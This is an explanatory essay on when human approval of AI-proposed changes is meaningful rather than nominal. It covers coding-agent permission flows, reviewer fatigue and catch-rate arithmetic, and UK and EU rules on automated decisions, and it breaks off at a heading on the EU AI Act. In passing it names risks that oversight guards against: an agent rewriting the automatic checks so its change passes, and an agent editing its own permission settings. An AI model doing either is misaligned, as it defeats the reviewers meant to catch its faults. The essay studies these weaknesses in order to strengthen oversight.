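# When human sign-off on AI-proposed changes is meaningful rather than nominal

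## What a sign-off is and what it is supposed to do

A sign-off is a person's recorded approval of a proposed change, and the change should not take effect without it. Managers sign off budgets, engineers sign off drawings, and programmers sign off each other's code. Many of the proposed changes now come from AI systems. Some are to software, and some are to AI systems themselves. Others concern people, as when a tool recommends which immigration case an official should act on next.

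A sign-off is meaningful if the reviewer stops or alters bad changes often enough that outcomes differ from what they would be without the review. Otherwise it is nominal, or a rubber stamp, even if the reviewer studies every proposal for an hour. The log entry looks the same whether the reviewer studied the proposal or approved it without reading.

### The path of one code change

Suppose a developer at an online shop asks an AI agent to make the checkout page retry failed card payments. An agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task in many steps, such as running commands and editing files. The early steps below follow Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. The later steps follow the rules that the code-hosting site GitHub sets for its own agent, Copilot.

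1. The agent reads the existing code and writes a plan. In Claude Code's plan mode, Anthropic explains, edits normally stay blocked until the developer approves the plan. The developer can say no here and send the agent back to planning.
2. The agent starts work. In Manual mode it shows a permission prompt, a request to approve one action, before most steps that edit a file, run a command or reach the network. The developer can refuse any of them.
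3. The agent submits a pull request, a packaged set of changes for others to review before it joins the project's main code. Automatic checks, such as tests, come next. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, these wait by default until a person presses a button, because the checks may have access to passwords and other secrets. A refusal here keeps the checks from running.
4. A reviewer reads the pull request and approves it or asks for corrections. If the project requires approvals, the approval of the developer who set Copilot to work does not count, and somebody else must say yes.
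5. Somebody merges the change into the main code, and the shop deploys it to customers. Where merging starts deployment automatically, the merge is the last chance to say no. After that the shop can roll the change back, but it cannot undo the annoyance of customers whose cards it charged twice.

A person's approval is needed at these points only where the settings require it, and both companies have made it easier to do without. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second AI model reviews actions in the developer's place, and Anthropic has made this mode the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) introduced a setting that lets automatic checks run on Copilot's changes without anyone's permission. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced another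 option in September, off by default, that lets Copilot's approval count toward the number a project requires. If an administrator turns it on and the project requires one approval, a pull request can meet the rule before any person has read it.

The developer can also interrupt. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026), a paper on agents that operate a computer for a user, lists pausing and taking over alongside plan previews and step confirmations. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call an approval requirement a "gate" because the process stops until the person acts. They call the power to interrupt a "switch" because the process continues unless the person acts. A distracted person therefore delays a change at a gate but lets it through at a switch. On their account, a mandatory sign-off is a gate, however routine it has become.

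### A decision about a person and a change to an AI system

The UK Home Office uses a tool named Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, or IPIC. The department's description of it appears in the ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024), a ruling by the UK's information regulator on a request for documents about the tool. IPIC uses rules written inside the department, not a trained model, to pick out cases that meet set conditions and list them in order of priority, each with a recommended next action. An official accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the Home Office sets no targets for accepting or rejecting. Accepting does not start the action, because staff must still enter it in the casework system, which on paper gives them a second chance to stop it.

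The campaign group Privacy International read the training materials differently. Its *Automating the hostile environment* points out that officials must explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one, and that they have longer to revise a rejection than an acceptance. The group fears that officials facing a backlog will accept recommendations because it is easier, and in August 2025 it raised its objections in a complaint to the regulator about automated recommendation tools in immigration operations. Both sides are arguing about the tool's design, but whether the officials' review is meaningful depends on how many wrong recommendations they stop.

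The reviewer has less to rely on in a case like this than with the checkout code. No automated test fails when a recommendation is wrong for the individual, and the days a person spends in detention by mistake can't be reversed like a code change.

Suppose the agent changes an AI system instead, by editing the lines that score answers in the training script for a company's next model. The pull request goes through the same five steps as the checkout fix, but a fault may appear only in the finished model's behaviour, and the reviewer has just the edited lines and perhaps a short trial run. An agent can also propose a change to the rules it runs under. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* includes an agent modifying its own permission settings among the actions that auto mode blocks by default. A person who approves such an edit may also be removing later permission prompts.

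### What would have happened without the reviewer

A sign-off is nominal if the same proposals would have gone through in the same form had the approval gate opened by itself. It is not enough that the reviewer's click caused the outcome, because when nothing can proceed without the click, it is a cause of every outcome, even if the reviewer never looked at the screen. Baum and Laux similarly argue that a person who must click "approve" on every decision, and does so without judgement, is part of the process but does not oversee it. They add that an alert person at a switch may protect people better than a perfunctory one at a gate.

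Comparing the outcomes with and without review reveals little about a single approval. When a reviewer properly approves a sound change, the outcome is the same as it would have been without review. The reviewer is valuable because they would have rejected a bad change. So the test has to cover many proposals, some of them bad, and measure what share of the bad ones the reviewer catches. The approval rate alone is not enough, because a careful reviewer of excellent proposals and a careless reviewer of poor ones could both approve 99% of them.

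The difference a sign-off makes must also be an improvement, since reviewers can block good changes and introduce errors of their own. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) therefore judge human oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe.

Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse benefit claimants of fraud and, if they did not answer, to begin taking money from their wages and tax refunds. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) reports that 93% of the accusations made without human involvement were wrong, compared with 44% of those in which a human reviewer took part. The reviewers probably helped, but cases were not assigned to them at random, so the gap may partly reflect easier or clearer cases. A review process that leaves 44% of fraud accusations false is also an inadequate safeguard.

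### Five conditions for a meaningful sign-off

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an effective overseer needs the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions and attention, and the intention to reduce the risk. Crootof and colleagues write about power, information, judgement and time. For sign-offs on proposed changes, it helps to consider five conditions: authority to refuse, information that could reveal a fault, competence to interpret that information, enough time and attention, and a review that takes place before the effect is irreversible. These conditions leave out intention, so a reviewer who meets all five but does not care about the risk may still approve a faulty change.

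Authority means that a reviewer's refusal takes effect and that the reviewer can refuse without being punished. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. Pressure from an employer can have the same effect, because reviewers who are free to disagree in principle may lose their jobs for it. Reporters at the health news site STAT, describing their series for the Online Journalism Awards, said that NaviHealth, a company owned by the insurer UnitedHealth, pressed employees to follow an algorithm's predictions of how long patients should stay in nursing homes. They said the company aimed to keep stays within 1% of the predicted days, and that employees who departed from the predictions risked dismissal. KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* quotes a NaviHealth spokesperson who denied that the algorithm decides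 coverage and called its predictions estimates only.

Even a reviewer with full authority cannot catch a fault that none of the available information reveals. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, an instrument showed an open valve as closed, and no instrument showed whether water covered the reactor core. The staff then took steps that uncovered the core. The same problem can arise in code review. GitHub tells reviewers to be especially alert when Copilot's proposal edits the files that define the automatic checks. A reviewer who sees only that all checks passed, and not that the proposal rewrote them, has no information that could reveal the fault.

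Competence is the ability to recognise a visible fault. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) gives the example of an experienced software developer who uses an agent to write code in an unfamiliar programming language. The developer does not notice mistakes specific to that language, and their general experience may even do harm by making the approval feel better founded than it is.

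Reviewers can stop checking carefully for several reasons. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes with many similar requests. A developer who has approved forty harmless commands in a morning is likely to approve the forty-first before reading to the end of the line, even if it deletes a branch that colleagues were working on. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking it against other evidence, and it can affect even the first request of the day. For example, a reviewer may stop looking after seeing Copilot's note that a pull request is ready to approve. Reviewers can also get bored. Sterz and colleagues describe a person overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job in which so little happens that anyone's mind would wander.

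Timing is the easiest condition to overlook, because a late request for approval looks like an early one. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes asking for approval after an irreversible action as "notification rather than control". For example, if an agent sends a customer's records to an outside service and then asks whether that was all right, the person has nothing left to decide. Later review can still be in time if the action can be undone. Claude Code has a mode in which the agent edits files freely and the developer reviews the changes afterwards. The developer can still discard ordinary edits to code under version control, which keeps the earlier versions.

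### Three purposes of a signature

Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a human may play in an automated process, including protecting the dignity of the person affected, slowing things down and preserving jobs. The three most relevant to sign-off on proposed changes are catching errors, assigning responsibility and satisfying a rule.

The "Signed-off-by" line in a contribution to the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, is meant to assign responsibility for the code. The kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* guidance forbids AI tools from adding this line, because only a human can legally certify where the code came from and that its licence is in order. The human who submits the code must review everything the AI wrote and take full responsibility for it. If the code later fails, the line shows whom to ask, but it doesn't show whether that person reviewed the code.

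A rule requiring sign-off is even easier to satisfy. If a project requires one approval, the record only has to contain one. People can treat laws that call for human involvement the same way, though some set a stricter test. Crootof and colleagues call this the "stand-in" role, in which the person's presence is proof that somebody did something about the risk. They suspect that many humans in automated processes now play this role.

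The record serves both of these purposes, and it is complete as soon as the reviewer clicks. Catching errors depends instead on what the reviewer could see, understand and refuse before clicking. In Claude Code, Shift+Tab ordinarily switches out of plan mode, but while the approval prompt is open it approves the plan. A developer who presses it out of habit, without reading the plan, has still met the tool's requirement for approval and become answerable for the plan.

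Responsibility of this kind can be unfair as well as useless for safety. Crootof and colleagues borrow the term "liability sponge" for a person who takes the blame for an outcome they could not affect, and Gaube and colleagues warn that giving overseers responsibility without the means to prevent harm creates an illusion of control. Sterz and colleagues argue that power, knowledge and self-control together make a person morally responsible, so a signer who lacks them may face discipline or a lawsuit but does not deserve the blame. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to state which role the human should play, because a person meant to correct errors must be able to change the result, while a liability sponge only has to be present.

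## How many bad changes a reviewer can be expected to catch

A sign-off is useful because of the bad proposals it stops, but the easiest thing to count is how many proposals the reviewer approves. Three other numbers lie behind that count. Let p be the share of proposals that are bad, h the catch rate (the share of bad proposals that the reviewer stops) and f the false rejection rate (the share of sound proposals that the reviewer wrongly stops). Then:

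rejection rate = p·h + (1 − p)·f

The approval rate is whatever remains.

### What an approval rate leaves open

Suppose a reviewer approved 97% of 1,000 proposed changes. The reviewer may have rejected exactly the 30 bad ones, so that p = 3%, h = 1 and f = 0, or may have rejected 3% at random without opening any. Random rejection makes h and f both 3%, so the rejection rate is 3% whatever p is. If 30 of the changes are bad, the random reviewer stops about one of them and about 29 good ones, and the changes that go live are as likely to be bad as they were before review.

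A high approval rate is weak evidence of anything unless we know p, the share of proposals that are bad. If an audit finds that 100 of the 1,000 proposals were bad, a reviewer who rejected only 30 caught at most 30% of them, even if every rejection was correct. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, notes that European and British regulators warn against agreeing with an algorithm too often, because the decisions may then count as solely automated. But frequent agreement may also mean that the algorithm is very accurate.

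A reviewer can also catch more bad changes by becoming stricter, without getting better at telling them from good ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, separates the two. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a paper on the oversight of AI recommendations, sensitivity is how far apart flawed and sound work look to the overseer, and the criterion is where the overseer draws the line. Suppose 3% of 1,000 proposals are bad, and a warning from management raises a reviewer's catch rate from 60% to 80% but the false rejection rate from 2% to 10%. The reviewer now stops six more bad changes and about 78 more good ones. That is worthwhile only if letting a bad change through does at least thirteen times as much harm as blocking a good one. Sensitivity is harder to raise than strictness because it depends partly on what the reviewer can see.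 Gaube and colleagues point out that a poor interface or too little time can keep people from noticing the relevant cues.

Specialists in English breast screening recalled fewer women for further tests as a session went on, but they found cancers at the same rate. A recall is the equivalent of rejecting a proposal. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, studied 360 specialists who read the mammograms of more than a million women. The recall rate fell from 4.66% at the start of a session to 3.24% by the 200th case since the specialist's last break, because the specialists raised fewer false alarms. A manager who saw only the recall rate might have thought they had stopped paying attention. The researchers could rule this out because they also counted the cancers that came to light in the three years after screening.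 A software team can do something similar only if it traces later failures back to the changes it approved.

### A reviewer with limited capacity

The identity treats the catch rate as one fixed number, but a reviewer may read the sixtieth proposal of the day less well than the first. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simple formula for this. After the reviewer has already looked at l proposals, the chance that they stop the next bad one is:

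r(l) = max(r_min, 1 − s·max(0, l − C))

The reviewer's capacity, C, is the number of proposals they can examine before their catch rate, r, starts to fall. Up to that point r is 1, meaning the reviewer catches every bad change. Each further proposal lowers r by s until r reaches its minimum, r_min.

With C = 25, s = 0.02 and r_min = 0.2, a reviewer is perfect through the 26th proposal, 60% reliable at the 46th, and down to the 20% floor by the 66th. Reliability averages 56.4% over 100 proposals. If there is one bad proposal somewhere in each group of ten, the reviewer can expect to catch about 5.6 of the ten bad proposals. The approval rate is then about 94%, compared with 90% for a reviewer who caught all ten.

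A filter could send the reviewer only 25 proposals and let the other 75 through unreviewed. If the reviewer never tires and catches every bad proposal among the 25, the filter does better than full review when the 25 include at least six bad ones, and worse when they include five or fewer. Choosing 25 at random would include only 2.5 bad ones on average, so a filter has to be much better than chance to be worth using.

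| Arrangement for 100 proposals, 10 of them bad | Bad proposals caught, on average |
|---|---|
| One reviewer reads 25 chosen at random | 2.5 |
| One reviewer reads all 100 as they arrive | 5.6 |
| One reviewer reads 25 that include 6 bad ones | 6.0 |
| One reviewer reads those 25 first, then the other 75 | 7.7 |
| Two reviewers read 50 each | 8.8 |

Under this formula, sorting the queue works better than shortening it. A review of a harmless proposal can cause a miss only if it comes before a bad proposal, so leaving the low-risk ones until last causes no extra misses. Shortening the queue makes more sense when nobody can sort it, as with permission prompts that an agent raises one at a time while it works. Where a law requires a person to review every decision, the organisation can't shorten the queue and has to sort it, add reviewers or slow the flow. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent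 Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and, when the load exceeds it, slowing the system down, pausing low-priority agents or bringing in more reviewers.

### Turan's simulation

Turan applied the formula to 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, from installing a package to running a disguised command that deletes files. Turan labelled 42 of them safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. Fixed rules scored the clear cases for risk, and an AI model scored the ambiguous ones. Every action at or above a chosen threshold went to a simulated reviewer, and the rest went ahead without review.

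With a reviewer capacity of 25, the best result came from sending the reviewer 64% of the actions. This still let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when sending everything. With a capacity of 50, the best share to send rose to 72%, which let 22% of the dangerous actions through, compared with 39% when sending everything.

Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it on people, and acknowledges that the result follows directly from that assumption. Turan also chose hard cases on purpose, so two-thirds of the actions were dangerous, and the simulated reviewer starts out perfect, which no real reviewer does. The simulation is a useful demonstration that full review can be worse than partial review, but its percentages are not forecasts for any real team. The results also depend heavily on the filter, which had to send nearly every safe action to the reviewer to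 make sure that every dangerous one was reviewed.

Turan had an AI model label the same actions in the roles of a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic reviewer and a strict compliance officer. Their agreement had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. Three simulated reviewers cannot establish how much human reviewers would disagree. But if people differ by a similar amount, both p and h depend on who decides what counts as bad, and so does whether a reviewer looks careful. Turan limits the argument to judgements of this kind. It does not cover bank fraud, for example, where the truth usually comes out and a bank can check whether its staff or its software predicts better.

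### Research on when to ask a person

Turan takes the main ideas from research on "learning to defer", in which a system learns which cases to decide itself and which to hand to a person. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) traces this research to Chow's 1970 work on classifiers that decline to answer when unsure. Madras and colleagues objected in 2018 that this approach ignores the person's error rate. Handing over a difficult case helps only if the person is more likely than the system to get it right.

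Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, treated human effort as a limited resource to divide among cases. They used eye photographs that doctors examine for damage caused by diabetes. Doctors alone made errors on about 5.5% of cases and an algorithm alone on 4%. Dividing the cases between them reduced the error rate to about 3.5%. The algorithm made no mistakes on roughly 40% of the images, so doctors could skip those and several could examine each of the harder ones.

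Alves and colleagues added a limit on each person's workload so that the system would not send every case to the best expert on the team. In tests with nine simulated fraud analysts, their method cut the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024) took account of the queue, because posts pile up when they arrive faster than moderators can read them, and the delay itself does harm.

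*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) simulates experts who improve briefly as they warm up and then decline, and its system tracks how many cases each has handled. Sharing the work between the experts and the AI gave better results than using either alone when the experts tired, but not when they stayed accurate. The argument for giving people fewer cases therefore depends on how quickly they tire.

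In most of these studies, the person decides the case from scratch. Someone who signs off on an AI system's proposal sees its answer first, which adds the risk of automation bias.

### How quickly people tire

The best evidence on fatigue comes from radiology, and it is mixed. Zhang and colleagues compare their curve with figures that Cowley and Gale published in 1997, in which the share of cancers that radiologists correctly flagged fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms. That decline is much smaller than in the worked example, where reliability drops from 100% to 20%. If it is steady, a reviewer with the same decline would catch about 7.2 of the ten bad proposals by reading all 100. If a filter sent the reviewer only 25 proposals, the reviewer could be expected to catch more than that only if the 25 included all ten bad ones.

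Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found no decline in the cancers caught over the course of 200 cases, but their specialists set their own pace and took breaks when they wanted. Not all workplaces allow this. The review *Fatigue in radiology* describes a study of ten trainee radiologists on shifts of more than ten hours. Major discrepancies between their first readings and the final ones appeared in 2% of reports from the last two hours, compared with 1% earlier. A larger study in the same review, covering 2.9 million examinations, linked both longer shifts and heavier workloads to more major discrepancies.

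A reviewer's capacity to catch bad changes therefore depends partly on the job, and an employer can raise it by letting reviewers set their own pace. None of these radiologists was approving an AI agent's work, but in experiments on that task, reviewers' catch rate also fell within a session.

A reviewer's attention also depends on how often proposals are bad. Sterz and colleagues note that automation bias is especially likely with a system that rarely fails, because it is then rational for people to focus on other things. So the catch rate h may fall as the share of bad proposals p falls. Suppose a better AI model cuts p from 10% to 2%, and the reviewer relaxes enough that h drops from 56% to 30%. Bad changes that get through fall from 4.4% of all proposals to 1.4%. The sign-off has become more nominal while the results have improved, and a team that looks only at results will not notice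 that it has lost nearly half of its protection against a bad batch.

### What an effective overseer needs

Fatigue is only one reason for a low catch rate. Sterz and colleagues define an effective overseer as one who has all four of the following: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Epistemic access includes knowing which action would reduce the risk, and fitting intentions include giving other interests their due weight.

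A catch rate can fall sharply if any one of these is missing. If refusals have no effect, h is zero however closely the reviewer reads. The reviewer's intentions also affect false rejections. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. This person has power, knowledge and self-control, and the many overrides might look like diligence. More ordinary conflicts arise when one employee has two jobs. A hiring manager who must both invite the best candidates and correct unfairness in the software that ranks them may find that each task interferes with the other.

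Working conditions also affect intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that motivating and satisfying work makes suitable intentions more likely. Sterz and colleagues expect that making people answer for their decisions will encourage attention, but they warn that overseers who must file a report after every override may let a doubtful output stand because they cannot easily justify rejecting it. The Home Office's IPIC tool could have this effect because it requires explanations only for rejections.

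Each of the four conditions can be met to a different degree. The overseer of a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone checking admissions advice may only need to be able to disregard it. Sterz and colleagues don't specify how fully the conditions must be met in a given setting, so we can't use their definition to decide whether a catch rate of 56% is acceptable. It is more useful for finding out why a measured catch rate is low.

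### When a sign-off protects the system

Green doubts that such conditions can make most oversight rules work. He surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on government algorithms. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, fourteen emphasise human discretion and seven call for "meaningful" human input. All of them rely on people to correct an algorithm's mistakes, but Green argues that most of the evidence suggests people cannot do this. People defer to bad advice, and when they override an algorithm, they often make the decision worse.

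Green argues that such rules can do harm as well as fail. They let an agency use an algorithm with known faults as long as a person has the final say. The person does not reliably correct the faults, but their presence reassures the public, so the agency can keep using a system it could not have defended without them. Austria's public employment service, for example, praised its algorithm for job seekers as objective and precise, and answered critics by calling it a mere "second opinion" that staff would review. Green thinks agencies should improve an algorithm that needs frequent overrides or stop using it. In terms of the identity, he wants them to lower p before they rely on h.

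One of his cases shows how little a good reviewer can do when p is very high. Police in Detroit arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work. The chief also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Out of 100 matches, a reviewer who rejected 90% of the wrong ones and none of the right ones would still let through almost ten wrong matches, along with four right ones.

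The companies behind the Detroit system also blamed the people who used it. Elish (2019) calls this pattern a moral crumple zone in *Moral Crumple Zones*. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a human operator with limited control absorbs the blame for an accident, which protects the technology's reputation. This is unfair to the operator, and people who believe the machine worked properly have little reason to fix it.

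Elish's examples include Three Mile Island, where the instruments misled the operators. Early headlines blamed human error, and the presidential commission wrote that the equipment would have kept the accident minor if not for human failures. Yet managers had known for weeks about the blocked pipe that set off the accident and had chosen not to shut the reactor down. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had misidentified her, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off while Uber's software was driving. Attention soon turned to the safety driver, who was facing possible criminal charges when Elish wrote. Elish also describes Tesla's 2015 proposal that drivers approve each automated lane change by clicking the turn signal.

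Elish herself sets out some of the limits of the moral crumple zone concept. She accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse, and she studies public perception of blame, not legal liability. Operators also do not take the blame for every failure. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. The operators had no way of knowing about the malfunction, and investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the public heard of it. Elish concludes that moral crumple zones are most likely to form immediately after a highly publicised accident.

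According to Sterz and colleagues, if the reviewer and the organisation both had the power, knowledge and self-control to prevent a harm, both are responsible, and blaming one does not excuse the other. People's own sense of responsibility seems to depend on similar conditions. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on human oversight, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less connected to a drone crash, than those who had one. Requiring a signature may therefore fail to make people feel responsible if the organisation gives them no real choice.

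Sterz and colleagues read Green's evidence more hopefully, calling the research mixed and citing cases in which operators did spot automated errors. They also describe a system that offers a short list of answers that very probably includes the right one. If the list has only one entry, the system decides; otherwise, a person chooses. On some tasks this has produced more accurate decisions. Green agrees that better design could help, but doubts that it can overcome a basic difficulty. Agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than people do, and then ask people to check them. The eye-disease results weaken that objection, since doctors improved on an algorithm that was better than them on average. But the doctors did so by diagnosing selected cases themselves, which is a different task from approving the algorithm's answers.

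Green also argues that better review would not fix an algorithm whose purpose is unjust, and might even make such an algorithm harder to oppose. Whether a tool should exist cannot be left to the person who checks its outputs. He would have agencies justify each algorithm in writing, with experimental evidence that people can oversee it, and obtain public approval before using it. In practice, an agency would have to estimate h and f before the first real decision. He therefore disagrees with Sterz and colleagues partly about who has the burden of proof, which he places on the agency that wants to rely on human review.

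## Legal tests for meaningful human involvement

Green would require agencies to show that people can oversee an algorithm before relying on that oversight. European and British law requires less. A review generally counts as meaningful if the reviewer had the power to change the decision and conducted the review properly, regardless of what share of the errors they caught.

### Article 22 and the European guidelines

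Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts solely automated decisions, which software makes about a person without meaningful human involvement. It applies to decisions that have legal effects, such as stopping a benefit, or that affect the person to a similar degree, such as refusing a loan. An organisation may make these decisions only under an exception, such as the person's explicit consent.

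The Article 22 restriction no longer applies once a person is meaningfully involved. Organisations therefore have a reason to add a human reviewer even if that person contributes nothing. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, tried to close this loophole in its guidelines. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft, quotes their warning that an organisation "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement". Oversight has to be more than "a token gesture". Under the guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

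When an exception permits a solely automated decision, Article 22 usually entitles the person affected to ask for human intervention afterwards. This helps people who know they can ask, but the original decision remains solely automated.

The guidelines are brief, and the Dutch authority acknowledged in its draft that nobody had yet fully defined meaningful intervention. It cited legal scholars who had found few precedents in the European or national courts. Existing cases include those about the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola and the German credit agency SCHUFA.

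### The UK's Article 22A

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten the rules on solely automated decisions. Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026, without affecting earlier decisions (Erskine-Fox, 2026, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). The old law banned solely automated decisions with narrow exceptions. The new law generally allows them, but organisations must give people information about the decision and let them respond to it, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Tighter limits remain for sensitive information, which the law calls special category data.

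Article 22A also puts the test into law, defining a decision as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision".

The new rules make it easier to admit that nobody really reviews a decision. An employer in that position used to need an exception, but can now often keep the system if it provides the safeguards. In principle this weakens the case for hiring people to click "approve". But the safeguards also cost money, and organisations may still prefer to describe their tools as something else. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment by the UK regulator, notes that many call their systems "decision support" or "AI-enabled analytics", which the ICO takes as a sign that many systems keep some human involvement. It also cites a government survey in which 84% of organisations that had adopted AI said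 they checked its outputs, and 67% reported significant checking. Those figures are self-reported and include uses of AI that involve no decisions about people. The regulator's recruitment research gives reason to doubt such reports, because some employers did not recognise that their decisions were probably solely automated.

The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from March, explains what "meaningful" requires. ADM stands for automated decision-making. The reviewer should:

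1. assess the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
2. be able to influence the outcome;
3. have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
4. have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
5. take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

A person can influence a decision without having the authority to change it, as when a clerk can attach a note for a manager to read but only the manager can alter the decision. The ICO does not present the list as complete. Organisations must also consider how much a decision relies on profiling, because reviewers often find it hard to explain or challenge a profile.

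The ICO's draft requires the review to take place before the organisation applies the decision to the person, while the reviewer can still change it. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's software sets credit limits in real time, and staff look at a case only if the customer challenges the result. The ICO finds no meaningful human involvement there. Entering the data for the software to process is not enough either. Designing or building the system also doesn't count, because that work happens long before any decision about a particular person and cannot change the outcome for them.

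Organisations should also record how the person was involved. A log with only a name and a time would hardly show that. The Home Office's IPIC tool does not require users to give reasons for accepting a recommendation, so a regulator would have little to examine in the cases where rubber-stamping is most likely.

### Spot checks and tired reviewers

The ICO wants reviewers to apply its criteria to every decision. It explains that occasional spot checks are not sufficient because they leave some decisions unchecked.

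This rule can leave an agency in a weaker legal position for using a review method that catches more errors. In the earlier worked example, a tiring reviewer caught slightly more bad proposals by reading a well-chosen 25 than by reading all 100. Suppose the proposals are decisions to stop people's benefits. Using a filter to pick the riskiest 25 for review is more careful than an occasional spot check, but the ICO's objection still applies because the other 75 decisions go out unchecked and count as solely automated.

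There is still a good argument for the rule. Article 22A protects individuals, and a person who wrongly loses a benefit among the unchecked 75 gains nothing from the agency's better average. The agency can also have the reviewer read the riskiest 25 first and then the rest, which catches more errors than the filter alone and involves a person in every decision. Or it can keep the filter, accept that 75 of the decisions are automated, and provide the safeguards for those. An agency in the EU could take the second option only if an Article 22 exception applied.

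The five criteria do not mention workload. A trained official with full authority and access to the whole file could still have 400 cases to finish by evening. That official would probably fail the requirement to "assess and review" each case, but their training certificates and job description would not show it.

### The UK guidance is still a draft

Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026), a law firm's briefing from August, reported that the consultation on the draft had closed on 29 May and that the regulator planned to publish the final guidance that summer. On 30 September a new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions. The regulator's powers did not change, according to the DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026), a government announcement. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech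 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, still described the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". The March draft was therefore still the regulator's most detailed reading of Article 22A then, and the wording may change.

A code of practice with more legal force should follow in 2027. According to Arnold & Porter, courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases, and the regulator must consider it when enforcing the law. The code may cover AI agents. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) describes a call for evidence that opened on 8 October and will inform the code. Automated decision-making is one of the call's six themes.

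### The Dutch guidance

The Dutch authority published its final guidance on 23 July 2025. Like the March draft, it covers people, technology and design, process, and governance. Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025), a Dutch government notice, describes it as a set of examples and questions to help organisations make human intervention more than symbolic. The draft came with a warning that it was not a checklist, since not every question suits every process.

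The British and Dutch approaches differ most clearly in their examples about lateness. In the ICO's example, a clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late several times, and an HR manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement. In the Dutch authority's example, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, and the assessor notices that the worker had a dentist appointment that day. A manager couldn't learn the reason for the lateness from the clocking-in data alone.

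The Dutch draft therefore encourages organisations to ask whether assessors have more information than the algorithm, and whether they can get it if they don't. Sometimes they may need to contact the person concerned. An algorithm might treat a very large amount as a sign of fraud when somebody has just misplaced a comma, or draw the wrong conclusion from an empty address field when the person's address is confidential for their protection. The Dutch authority warns that the decision might still count as solely automated if assessors cannot consider such circumstances.

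It also describes how a reviewer with formal authority can lose confidence or independence. In one example, an assessor interviews a job applicant and doubts their leadership qualities, but an algorithm has given the applicant a 9 based on the cover letter. The assessor may start to doubt their own judgement, which is harder to explain than a number. In another, an intermediary handling insurance claims tells both the algorithm's designers and the assessors not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. The assessors can change a decision, but they know that doing so regularly would harm their standing. Assessors also have biases of their own, so the authority does not assume that more human judgement is always better.

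The final guidance's requirements for the process include manageable workloads, appropriate timing and real authority to override, according to *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, a summary by the regulation-tracking service Digital Policy Alert. The guidance also calls for interfaces that prevent automation bias, and for continuing monitoring with metrics that include override rates.

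An override rate is evidence of what reviewers do, not just what they are allowed to do. But it is the same measure as the rejection rate, so it cannot show whether reviewers stopped the right decisions. To find that out, organisations have to re-examine a sample of the decisions that reviewers accepted and count the errors. An override rate close to zero is still a useful warning if other evidence, such as successful appeals, shows that the algorithm makes many mistakes.

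### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

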